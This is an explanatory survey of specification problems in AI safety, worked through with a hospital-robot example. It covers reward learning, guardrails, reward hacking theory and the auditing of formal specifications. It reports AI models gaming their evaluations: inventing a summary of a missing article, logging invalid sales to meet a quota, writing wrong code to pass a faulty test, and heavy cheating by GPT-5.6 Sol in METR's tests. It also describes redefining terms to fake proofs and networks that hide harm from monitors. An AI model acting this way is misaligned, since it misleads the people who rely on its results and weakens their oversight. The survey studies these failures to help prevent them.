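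A porter who knows that the robot is learning could mop up the wet patch and then walk straight across. Mopping delays his trip to the pharmacy, but it shows the robot that he was avoiding the water. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, reports a proof that acting as if alone, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes people do, is not optimal in this game.

The game can be solved as a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information, but the number of actions to consider grows exponentially with the number of possible rewards. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the person knows the reward. Their method also drops the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In the larger problems they could then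 solve, the person's best strategy was to teach, and the robot achieved more by interpreting the person's actions as lessons.

Cooperation gives the robot better evidence, but the approach still assumes that the person knows what they want, that the robot considers the right reward function possible, and that the robot has a good model of how the person chooses actions. For example, a robot that expects people to be teaching it may see a porter run through water on the floor because he is late for his shift, and conclude that wet floors are safe.

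Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later applied a similar idea to written objectives. In inverse reward design, which the survey also describes, the robot treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the setting they had in mind. A designer who was thinking of flat corridors may have written nothing about stairs. The robot should conclude that it doesn't know how the designer feels about stairs, rather than assume that stairs are harmless.

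### Acting while unsure

If several specifications fit the evidence, a system can choose the action with the best worst-case result across them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) does this with the set of all reward functions consistent with people's feedback. The choice depends on what the set contains. If one of the reward functions describes a porter who secretly wants to get wet, the robot has to allow for that possibility too.

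Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use probabilities to exclude such theories. A theory τ predicts the data *D* and the chance of harm *H* if the system takes action *x*. The researchers compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overrule that member, but always acting on the most pessimistic view would let a single eccentric member block every action. They therefore use the most pessimistic view among the members whose theories remain plausible.

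To decide which theories are plausible, rank them from most to least probable given the data. A theory stays in the plausible set if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Let τ* be the true theory and P(τ*) its probability before any data arrive. If α is less than δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ:

P(*H* | *x*, τ*, *D*) ≤ max over plausible τ of P(*H* | *x*, τ, *D*)

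This holds at every moment and for every action at once, even if the data change over time.

In the wet patch example, the engineers might consider it 95% likely that the detour is just quicker and 5% likely that the patch is dangerous. Both theories predict the detours, so the demonstrations don't change these figures. If the patch is harmless, the robot has a 0.1% chance of injuring someone by crossing it, and if it is dangerous, a 20% chance. The average is about 1.1%, so a limit of 2% on the average risk would let the robot cross. With α at 0.004, both theories count as plausible, so the bound is 20% and the robot stays out of the water. If the dangerous theory is true, this α is low enough to guarantee the bound with 90% confidence.

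The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list with a probability above zero. It also requires a smaller α as the list grows. With a million equally likely theories, 90% confidence requires α to be below one in ten million, so theories with almost no support can block an action. The system must also calculate the probabilities, which is infeasible for detailed theories of the world, and it needs data that carry information about harm.

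A sensor that someone can knock off the wall is a problem here too, because a theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm agree until the recording fails. But if α is small enough, both theories stay in the plausible set. The system can then avoid ever tampering with the sensor, provided that tampering counts as harm under the theory about actual harm.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has up to ten features, and one of 1,024 possible hidden lists determines which features pay out. The agent learns about the list from its winnings. If a single payout is too high, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable arms are the most dangerous. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit.

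The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns with several guardrails:

| How the guardrail estimates the risk | Result |
|---|---|
| It knows the true list | Almost no explosions under a strict limit, but many when the limit was 10% per turn |
| It averages over all lists | No explosions under a strict limit, but many under a looser one |
| It takes the worst plausible list, with α near 0 | Few explosions, but it blocked almost every arm and earned little |
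| It takes the worst plausible list, with α near 1 | It rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent |

For intermediate values of α, the bound performed slightly better or slightly worse than the simple average. Every list starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence in the bound requires α to be below about 0.00005. The theorem therefore applies only when the guardrail is extremely cautious. The failures under the 10% limit happen instead because the risks add up, as with the crossing robot, here to a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 turns.

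Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem. They also list the problem that, in practice, a neural network would have to estimate the risk, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to find the network's mistakes.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed building such a guardrail from a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. It would assign probability to all the theories that fit the data, favouring simple ones, to avoid becoming overconfident in any one theory.

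*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. It proposes training a network to estimate the probability that any statement in ordinary language is true. The training data would record most human writing as claims that somebody made. For example, the data would state as fact that a porter said the floor was safe, and the network would have to infer whether it was. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, to avoid teaching the network to steer events. The paper gives requirements for converting text into this form but no finished algorithm.

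The guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it gives no answer. It measures both in log-odds, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), and withholds the answer if the increase is at least α, a threshold unrelated to the α above. A guardrail for actions would compare each action with a safe default in the same way. In the wet-patch example, suppose that waiting carries a 0.1% chance of injury. Crossing raises the average risk to 1.1%, an increase of 2.4 in log-odds, so with a threshold of 1 the robot doesn't cross. But the same threshold would allow an action that raised the risk from 10% to 20%, an increase of only 0.8, so a hospital would probably want an absolute limit as well.

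The main theorem concerns the danger that training produces a network that hides harm from its own guardrail. Among networks that fit the training objective about equally well, let *R* be the largest share that are dangerous before training, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply this share. Then:

P(training produces a dangerous network) ≤ *C* × *R*

Bengio and colleagues say the proof is simple algebra once one assumes that *C* is finite. The bound is useful only if the product is small. They argue that *R* is tiny because a network would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that *C* is modest because nothing in training rewards such coordination. These are plausibility arguments, and nobody has yet measured either number for a real system.

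The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data. If the data contain no sign that a floor cleaner is toxic, even an honest network will miss the danger.

People still have to say what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues let them describe it in ordinary language. The network's risk estimate accounts for several interpretations of an ambiguous description, so a dangerous interpretation raises the estimate. The researchers call choosing the right description a very difficult normative question and leave it open. In designing the guardrail, they also assume that staying silent is the safe option. Where it isn't, as with the ventilators, they say designers would need a different default and a separate analysis of the threshold.

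## Why does optimisation expose gaps in a specification?

A hospital porter told to deliver medicines and meals as fast as he can will still stop for a patient who calls out, even though nobody told him to. An optimising system has no reason to stop unless its objective includes one. It compares many ways of behaving and picks the one that scores best, which may be very different from what happens in ordinary cases, where following the instruction also achieves what the hospital intended.

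This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) quotes its popular form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and gives the example of exams. Marks usually reflect knowledge, but students with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises their marks without adding to their knowledge.

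### Omissions, proxies and loopholes

An objective can leave something out. If the hospital rewards its robot only for deliveries, answering patients' calls counts for nothing.

An objective can also rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. The hospital might measure how quickly the robot switches off a patient's call light, but the robot can switch off the light and leave without helping. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several reasons why improving a proxy may not improve its target. The relationship between them may hold in the normal range but fail at extremes. It may not be causal, just as carrying an umbrella is associated with rain but doesn't cause it. An intelligent agent may also manipulate the proxy.

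Even if the hospital chooses the right quantity, the program that calculates it can have a loophole. If the program skips calls with no recorded start time, the robot can improve its average by losing the start times of slow calls. The hospital then has to repair the program, whereas an omission requires a new term in the objective and a bad proxy requires a better measurement.

### A worked example

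Suppose the robot has nine hours a day to divide among medicines (*m*), meals (*f*) and calls (*c*). Each task is worth the square root of the hours it gets, so the first hour on a task does more good than the fifth. The true value of a day is √*m* + √*f* + √*c*, but the hospital's objective leaves out the calls and counts only √*m* + √*f*. At first the robot spends most of its time on calls, and then it starts to optimise:

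| Medicines | Meals | Calls | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The objective rises at every step, but the true value rises only until the hours are evenly split, then falls below its starting point. Taking the last hour away from calls raises the objective by 0.24 and lowers the true value to the patients by 1. An engineer who checked only the first three rows would conclude that the objective worked.

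### When an omission has unlimited cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that the last row is typical in a model where people value several attributes of the world and a shared limit means that raising one eventually requires lowering another. The system's objective increases with some attributes and ignores at least one. If the system settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could score higher by lowering an ignored attribute further and using the freed resources to raise one it counts.

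Hours can't fall below zero, so the robot's loss is limited. A second theorem describes when the loss has no limit. It makes these assumptions:

- More of any attribute is always better for people.
- For any level of value *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- The system raises its objective as far as it can, and nobody changes the objective along the way.

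Then for every *u*, however low, there is a level *B* such that if an ignored attribute can fall below *B*, optimisation eventually lowers the true value to *u* or below. If the second condition fails, this result need not hold for at least one incomplete objective.

For example, suppose three hospital wards share £9,000. Each pound a ward holds is worth 1 to the hospital, and each pound of overdraft is worth −2. The system's objective counts only the first two wards, and the third can borrow up to £100,000. The system therefore gives the first two wards £109,000 and leaves the third £100,000 in debt, for a total value to the hospital of 109,000 − 200,000 = −91,000. If the third ward can borrow £1 million, the total is −991,000.

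The theorem doesn't apply if the system keeps every ignored attribute at its original level. Any gain in a suitable objective is then a real gain. But the system would have to leave unchanged many things that nobody has written down, which is also the problem with penalties for side effects.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for people to keep changing the objective so that it always names the attributes that matter most at the margin. In the table, an extra hour of medicines or meals is worth more than an hour of calls until the even split, where all three are worth the same. The original objective is therefore right for the first two steps, and people should replace it or stop the robot at the third. This works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with changes to its objective. If the robot might waste resources,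 the choice with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a simplified reward function can ever be safe to maximise. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

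Here *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected total rewards under the two reward functions. If one is the proxy and the other the true reward, some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the true one.

They proved that two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. A useful proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is therefore always hackable.

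One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. The proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always cleans a room or never does, the proxy is safe, because a higher proxy score never means fewer clean rooms. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can randomise whether it cleans a room. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

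The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the best, or only those that nearly always take the same action in a given state. But with a finite set of distinct policies, every reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that ranks them differently.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a proxy for washing dishes is hackable because a policy that solved climate change and left the plates dirty would be better for the world, but a dishwashing robot is unlikely to discover that policy. The theorem shows that a bad change of policy exists, but not that training will find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to what people worry about. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some existing behaviour, and counts an optimised policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is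 lower than that of the existing behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as the less strict of the two.

A proxy can also be hackable but accurate enough that little goes wrong. If the proxy *P* is within ε of the true value *T* for every available policy, maximising the proxy loses at most 2ε. Write π_P for the policy the proxy ranks highest and π_T for the truly best one. Then:

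*T*(π_P) ≥ *P*(π_P) − ε ≥ *P*(π_T) − ε ≥ *T*(π_T) − 2ε

The condition has to hold for every policy, but engineers usually measure the error only on ordinary ones. Suppose the hospital's objective counts calls as if they always got three hours, which adds a constant 1.73. On days when calls get between two and four hours, the error is at most 0.32, so the engineers might expect to lose at most 0.64. But the robot maximises the objective by giving calls no time. The error is then 1.73, and the actual loss is 0.95.

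If the error in a score has no fixed limit, the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how often very large errors occur. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), heavy optimisation remains useful when extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. Otherwise, the highest score may mostly reflect a large error.

### Stopping early

Since the true reward often rises before it falls, one remedy is to stop training before the fall, and Karwowski and colleagues worked out when to stop. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. A reward function is then a direction, and training moves the point towards higher proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one is less than 90°, training at first increases both rewards. Eventually the point reaches the edge of the achievable region and has to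 move along it, which may reduce the true reward.

Suppose the engineers know that the two directions differ by at most an angle θ. If training now moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it could be moving at an angle of θ + φ to the true one. The true reward is sure not to fall as long as θ + φ is at most 90°, which is the same as:

cos φ ≥ sin θ

The left side is the proxy's rate of improvement as a fraction of its maximum rate. If θ is 30°, the engineers should stop once that fraction is below one half.

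Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall. But it stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ might fall, and stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the engineers underestimate θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the result is as bad as with no rule. They could estimate θ by having experts judge the true reward, but that again requires finding out what people want.

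Another way to limit optimisation is quantilisation, in which the system picks at random from, say, the top tenth of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. *Embedded Agency* warns that narrowing this fraction seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects to weaker optimisation in general, because it restricts the system's planning even where the objective is right and so reduces performance too much.

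### Specifications that a system can fully satisfy

Guaranteed Safe AI limits optimisation pressure through the specification itself, which Dalrymple and colleagues require a system to be able to satisfy completely. A ceiling on the score isn't enough, since a system that maximises its probability of safety would still try to raise it from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, whatever it had to sacrifice. The pressure ends only because every value in the permissible set counts as a pass.

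In the example, the hospital could replace its objective with a requirement to spend at least three hours on medicines and at least three on meals. The even split meets this requirement, so a robot with no other goal has no reason to take time away from calls.

But a useful robot also has a task. Suppose it must deliver as many medicines as possible while meeting both minimums. It spends six hours on medicines, three on meals and none on calls, for a true value of √6 + √3, or about 4.18, slightly worse than the 4.24 it reached by maximising the original objective. The specification no longer gives the robot a reason to neglect the patients' calls, but the task does, and the specification doesn't forbid it.

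Adding a minimum of two hours for calls fixes this. The robot then chooses four, three and two hours, worth 5.15, close to the best possible. The hospital has to know that calls matter, but it doesn't have to know the exact value of each task, and slightly wrong minimums do little damage. A satisfiable specification therefore makes errors in the numbers much less harmful, but it doesn't protect anything its writers forgot.

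A minimum requirement also has to be measured. If the robot's log is the only record of time spent on calls, time spent standing outside a patient's door may count towards the minimum. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a proxy for harm can match people's judgement in normal situations but reliably fail when a system optimises for it. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for a system that is good at planning.

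### Evidence from recent models

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models, mostly from 2025, in eight settings where an unintended action earned a high score. Every model took such actions at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often.

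In one setting, models had to summarise several articles, but the file for one of them was empty. The models learned that the scoring program checked only whether the answer was in the right format, and some invented a summary of the missing article.

A threshold with no reward for exceeding it relieves the pressure of optimisation only if the system can reach it honestly. Two other settings show this limit of satisfiable specifications. In one, a sales assistant had a quota that its valid sales couldn't reach, and some models recorded invalid sales to meet it. In the other, a program had to pass a set of tests that included an incorrect one, and some models wrote code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass it.

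Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training involved code. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since before the training some models made too little progress on complicated tasks to exploit them. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw, or letting it give up, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

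Gaming can also undermine the tests that people use to judge a model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, met this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts, as Research & Development World reported:

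| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed most of the evidence on several long tasks, and the highest figure is far beyond the range the tests can measure. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had received sensitive information.

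How often models cheat varies greatly between tests. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks but in over 30% on research engineering tasks. The same paper cites a benchmark of 13 models in which the newest Claude models never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used one in 13.9% of cases. Closing loopholes in the benchmark's environment cut exploits by 87.7%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's behaviour in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another. A low rate on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model won't exploit gaps in a different specification.

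### Proofs that change the definitions

Even if a proof checker accepts only valid steps, a system that can edit the definitions can make a theorem easy to prove. Suppose it has to prove G ¬injury, which means that nobody is ever injured. If it redefines "injury" as a condition that is false in every state, the proof takes one line, and the checker accepts it. The system could also add an axiom that contradicts an existing one, since anything follows from a contradiction.

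Rehan and colleagues call this "formal proof cheating" and list it alongside reward hacking as a known failure. They report no experiment on it, so their paper doesn't show how often AI systems do it.

Developers can prevent both tricks by keeping the definitions and axioms in a file that the system can't edit, and by having the checker list every axiom the proof uses. This protects definitions that people have already approved. But if an AI system also wrote the definitions, as at Level 5 on the scale of specifications, someone still has to read them to catch flaws such as a definition of "injury" that never applies to anyone.

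## How can one check that a specification says what was meant?

A verifier can compare a system with its specification, but no program can compare the specification with what people want, because that exists only in their heads. Lahiri therefore argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. A hospital could compare a formula with its written policy, but someone would still have to check that the policy says what the hospital wants.

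It therefore matters how well people understand formal statements. Researchers often say that people can interpret rules in temporal logic, unlike the inner workings of a neural network. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

### Reading and writing temporal logic

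Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, ran such tests for linear temporal logic. They began after a talk on robot planning in which neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of the logic spotted a mistake in the introduction. They first had 90 students invent and answer translation questions. They then gave the most revealing questions to three more groups, who translated formulas into English and English into formulas:

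| Group | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Suppose the hospital wants its robot to stop for good once a fire alarm sounds. The correct formula is G(alarm → G still). Without the second G, it becomes G(alarm → still), which lets the robot move again as soon as the alarm stops.

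When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 misunderstood "until". They overlooked that it requires the second event to happen. Because of this requirement, the hospital robot broke its rule when it waited forever beside a man who had fainted.

These error rates probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary formulas, because the researchers chose questions that had already produced mistakes. Some wrong answers also came from ambiguous English, as when people took "blue will turn on" to mean that the light must be off first. But even the experienced researchers got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong, and the sentences were much simpler than a hospital's safety policy.

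Auditing a specification is harder than translating it, because the auditor has to consider every behaviour it permits. Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to do this for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home without getting caught. Each participant saw 30 specifications in signal temporal logic and chose one of three answers for each:

- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
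- Some plan satisfies it but loses.
- No plan can satisfy it.

On average, they got 45% right. Half of the specifications in the pool guaranteed a win, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%.

The participants usually recognized specifications that guaranteed a win, but they also usually approved those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongly approving a specification is the more dangerous mistake in a safety audit, because the auditor's job is to find the plans that fail.

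Showing participants some of the specifications as indented English or decision trees instead of formulas made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols weren't the main obstacle. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The task was new to all the participants, so engineers who know their system well may do better.

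### Experts who write faulty rewards

A reward function can be just a list of numbers, but experts get these wrong too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid. Food was in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps and was supposed to spend as few of them hungry as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

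The participants had to choose a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have been correct, and the available algorithms could learn from it. But 53% of the participants wrote a reward function that failed to encode the task. One of them chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
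| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat, even though each number seems a reasonable judgement of how good its state is. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on most steps, whereas one that sets out for distant food may become thirsty on the way and lose a point per step until it gets back to the water. Most of the experts judged the states one at a time like this, although the agent maximises the total reward.

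The faults also depended on the layout. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the reward functions worked, but when they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. Someone who tested only the easier layout would have approved many faulty rewards.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method for automatically finding revealing test environments. In tests with a simulated designer, it led to better reward functions than choosing environments at random or picking those that looked hardest. One revealing environment was a road with only two other cars, where the simulated self-driving car crashed.

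Another approach is to ask people which behaviour they prefer and check whether the reward function ranks the behaviours the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of this agreement. In the grid, a person would prefer an agent that eats to one that only drinks, but the faulty reward function would rank them the other way round. The paper warns that the measure can mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't match what they believe.

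### Bugs in verified software

Specification errors can survive in software that experts have verified. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

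In the mailing-list thread *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Faria (2017) quotes researchers who found bugs in the specifications of verified systems, in auxiliary tools, and in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the rest of the computer. They found none in the verified protocols, despite searching them for more than eight months.

The proofs had therefore worked, and the errors were in what the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues contrast this with unverified systems, where protocol bugs do occur. Jones (2017) objected in the same thread that a fair comparison would give another technique the same resources and test which produced more reliable software.

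A specification can promise too little or too much. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of whether a system should carry out each request at most once. Suppose a hospital's computer orders a dose, receives no reply and sends the order again. If the specification leaves out "at most once", a verified system may deliver two doses.

### Checking one small specification

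Engineers have several ways to look for errors of this kind. Suppose a robot hands out painkillers on a ward, and patients must wait at least four hours between tablets. An engineer writes:

G(dose → no further dose for 4 hours)

Here "dose" means that the robot is handing over a painkiller.

A satisfiability check uses a solver to determine whether any trajectory satisfies the specification, which reveals outright contradictions. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) gives one method for rules with time limits. But the check can miss a conflict that arises only in some situations. Suppose the hospital adds the rule that a patient in pain gets a tablet within an hour. If a patient takes a tablet at 8:00 and is in pain again at 9:00, the robot can't obey both rules. The specification still passes the check, because both rules hold on a day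 when nobody is in pain. To find the conflict, the engineer has to limit the check to trajectories in which pain returns this soon after a tablet.

The formula G(red) U ¬red, a common wrong answer in a study by Greenman and colleagues, would also pass. Under the usual definition of "until", it is true if the light is off from the start, although they call it unsatisfiable because a light can't stay on forever and also go off.

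A specification can also hold only because its condition never occurs. Suppose the ward installs a new medicine cabinet, and this removes the signal that made "dose" true. The world model then contains no doses, so the formula holds for every controller, including one that hands out a tablet every ten minutes. A vacuity check can catch this. The engineer replaces "no further dose for 4 hours" with "false" and runs the verifier again. If the new formula also holds, "dose" never happens in the model. But the check passes once a single dose is possible, and it can't show whether four hours is the right interval.

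People can test a specification on cases where they already know the right answer. A nurse might say that tablets at 8:00 and 13:00 are acceptable, but tablets at 8:00 and 10:00 are not. The formula gives the right result for both. She then adds a case where one patient gets a tablet at 8:00 and another gets one at 8:10. This should pass, but it violates the formula, which doesn't distinguish between patients. The engineer corrects this by applying the rule to each patient separately. Tests can show that a rule is too strict or too lax, but only in situations that somebody has thought of.

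Software can suggest more situations. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates examples of what a formula means so that the person who wrote it can compare them with what they intended. The researchers used it to formalise dangerous traffic situations and found it useful even for people with a background in logic, though they based this on their own experience, not on an experiment.

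Mutation starts with acceptable behaviour and alters it to see whether the specification rules out the result. Suppose a patient is in pain at 8:00 and 13:00 and gets one painkiller each time. The engineer tries four changes:

| Change | Result under the corrected formula |
|---|---|
| The second tablet comes at 10:00 | Violation |
| The patient gets two tablets at 8:00 | No violation |
| The patient gets the wrong drug at 13:00 | No violation |
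| The patient gets no tablets at all | No violation |

The double dose passes because "dose" is true at 8:00 however many tablets the robot hands over, which is a serious fault in the formula. The last result may be acceptable if another rule requires the robot to treat pain, so a person still has to judge each case. Mutation also misses rules that are too strict, because it checks only whether the formula excludes bad behaviour.

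If the engineer has two candidate specifications, a solver can look for a trajectory that satisfies one and violates the other. Suppose the second candidate allows each patient one tablet per four-hour round, with rounds starting at 8:00, 12:00 and so on. Tablets at 11:55 and 12:05 satisfy this rule but violate the first. A nurse who can't read either formula can still say that ten minutes is too short. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method for learning formulas from a person who only labels trajectories and answers questions in ordinary language.

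This comparison can't reveal an error that both candidates share. Here, both count only the tablets the robot hands over. If a nurse gives a patient a tablet at 9:00 and the robot gives the same patient another at 10:00, the robot breaks neither rule.

The engineers had assumed that all painkillers come from the robot. A run-time monitor could test this assumption by comparing the cabinet's stock with the robot's records, and stop the robot if a tablet is missing. It would not detect a tablet that a visitor brought from home, or show that the rule itself is wrong. If the drug requires six hours between tablets but the rule allows them closer together, the patient could take too much even though every observation fits the world model.

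### Measuring the quality of a specification

Lahiri proposes turning tests and mutations into two measures. Let *T* be a set of tests, each with an input *i* and a correct output *o*. A specification *S* is sound on these tests if it accepts every correct output:

*S*(*i*, *o*) is true for every (*i*, *o*) in *T*

A specification's completeness is the share of altered outputs that it rejects. The corrected painkiller rule is sound on the nurse's acceptable cases and has a completeness of 25% on the four changes. Engineers need both measures because a specification can be sound by accepting everything or reach 100% completeness by rejecting everything. They can calculate both before anyone writes the program.

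The completeness score depends on which changes the engineers try. If they only moved the second tablet to various times before noon, the painkiller rule would score 100% and they would miss the double dose. Lahiri says the changes should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems naturally make, and considers this one reason completeness is hard to measure.

The evidence so far comes mostly from small programming problems. The measures exposed the error that expert reviewers had missed in GPT-4's specification for the common elements of two lists. Across the evaluation, the measures revealed three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

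Lahiri also reports an experiment with TiCoder, a tool that helps developers check AI-written code. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree and asks the developer about the results. For example, if the task is to find the elements shared by the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], TiCoder may ask whether the answer should be [2, 2]. If the developer says no, the tool discards every program that keeps the repeated number. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%.

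This is a large improvement, but it was measured on tasks where a developer can judge an example at a glance. A nurse judging a hospital robot's behaviour might have to watch a whole shift. Even for ordinary software, AI-written specifications caught only one in eight of the real bugs collected from large Java projects.

### Using AI to audit specifications

Ammann argues that as proofs become easier to produce, what people have to trust is increasingly the specifications and the assumptions around them. If AI systems write thousands of proofs and a small, reliable program checks each one, people no longer need to read the proofs, but they still need to know whether "dose" in the specification includes tablets given by a nurse. A hospital that buys a robot also needs evidence that the proof applies to the software in that robot, not to an earlier version.

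ARIA's programme therefore plans to build tools that show auditors unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The aim is to let a small team of people audit the work of a much larger number of AI agents. AI systems could do much of the search for these, since they can try many more altered trajectories than a nurse could think of.

However, the AI system that audits a specification may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote it. Suppose 10% of the formulas an AI system writes are wrong, and an auditor misses one error in five. If the misses are independent of the kind of error, 2% of the formulas contain an error that nobody finds. Now suppose half of the errors come from a misreading that the auditor shares, so that it misses all of those. The undetected errors rise to:

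5% + (5% × 0.2) = 6%

A second auditor with the same misreading would reduce this only to 5.2%.

Auditors from different developers may share fewer errors. When language models from three companies judged answers against OpenAI's Model Spec, they often disagreed, which suggests that they don't all misread a rule in the same way. People can examine the cases where the auditors disagree. But different models learn from much of the same text, so they may still share some misreadings.

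People also have reason to be cautious about AI help with formal statements. In a survey by Collins and colleagues, 73% of respondents who used AI at least sometimes in their mathematical work complained that it was unreliable. The survey had only 31 respondents and dates from late 2025, before AI agents became common.

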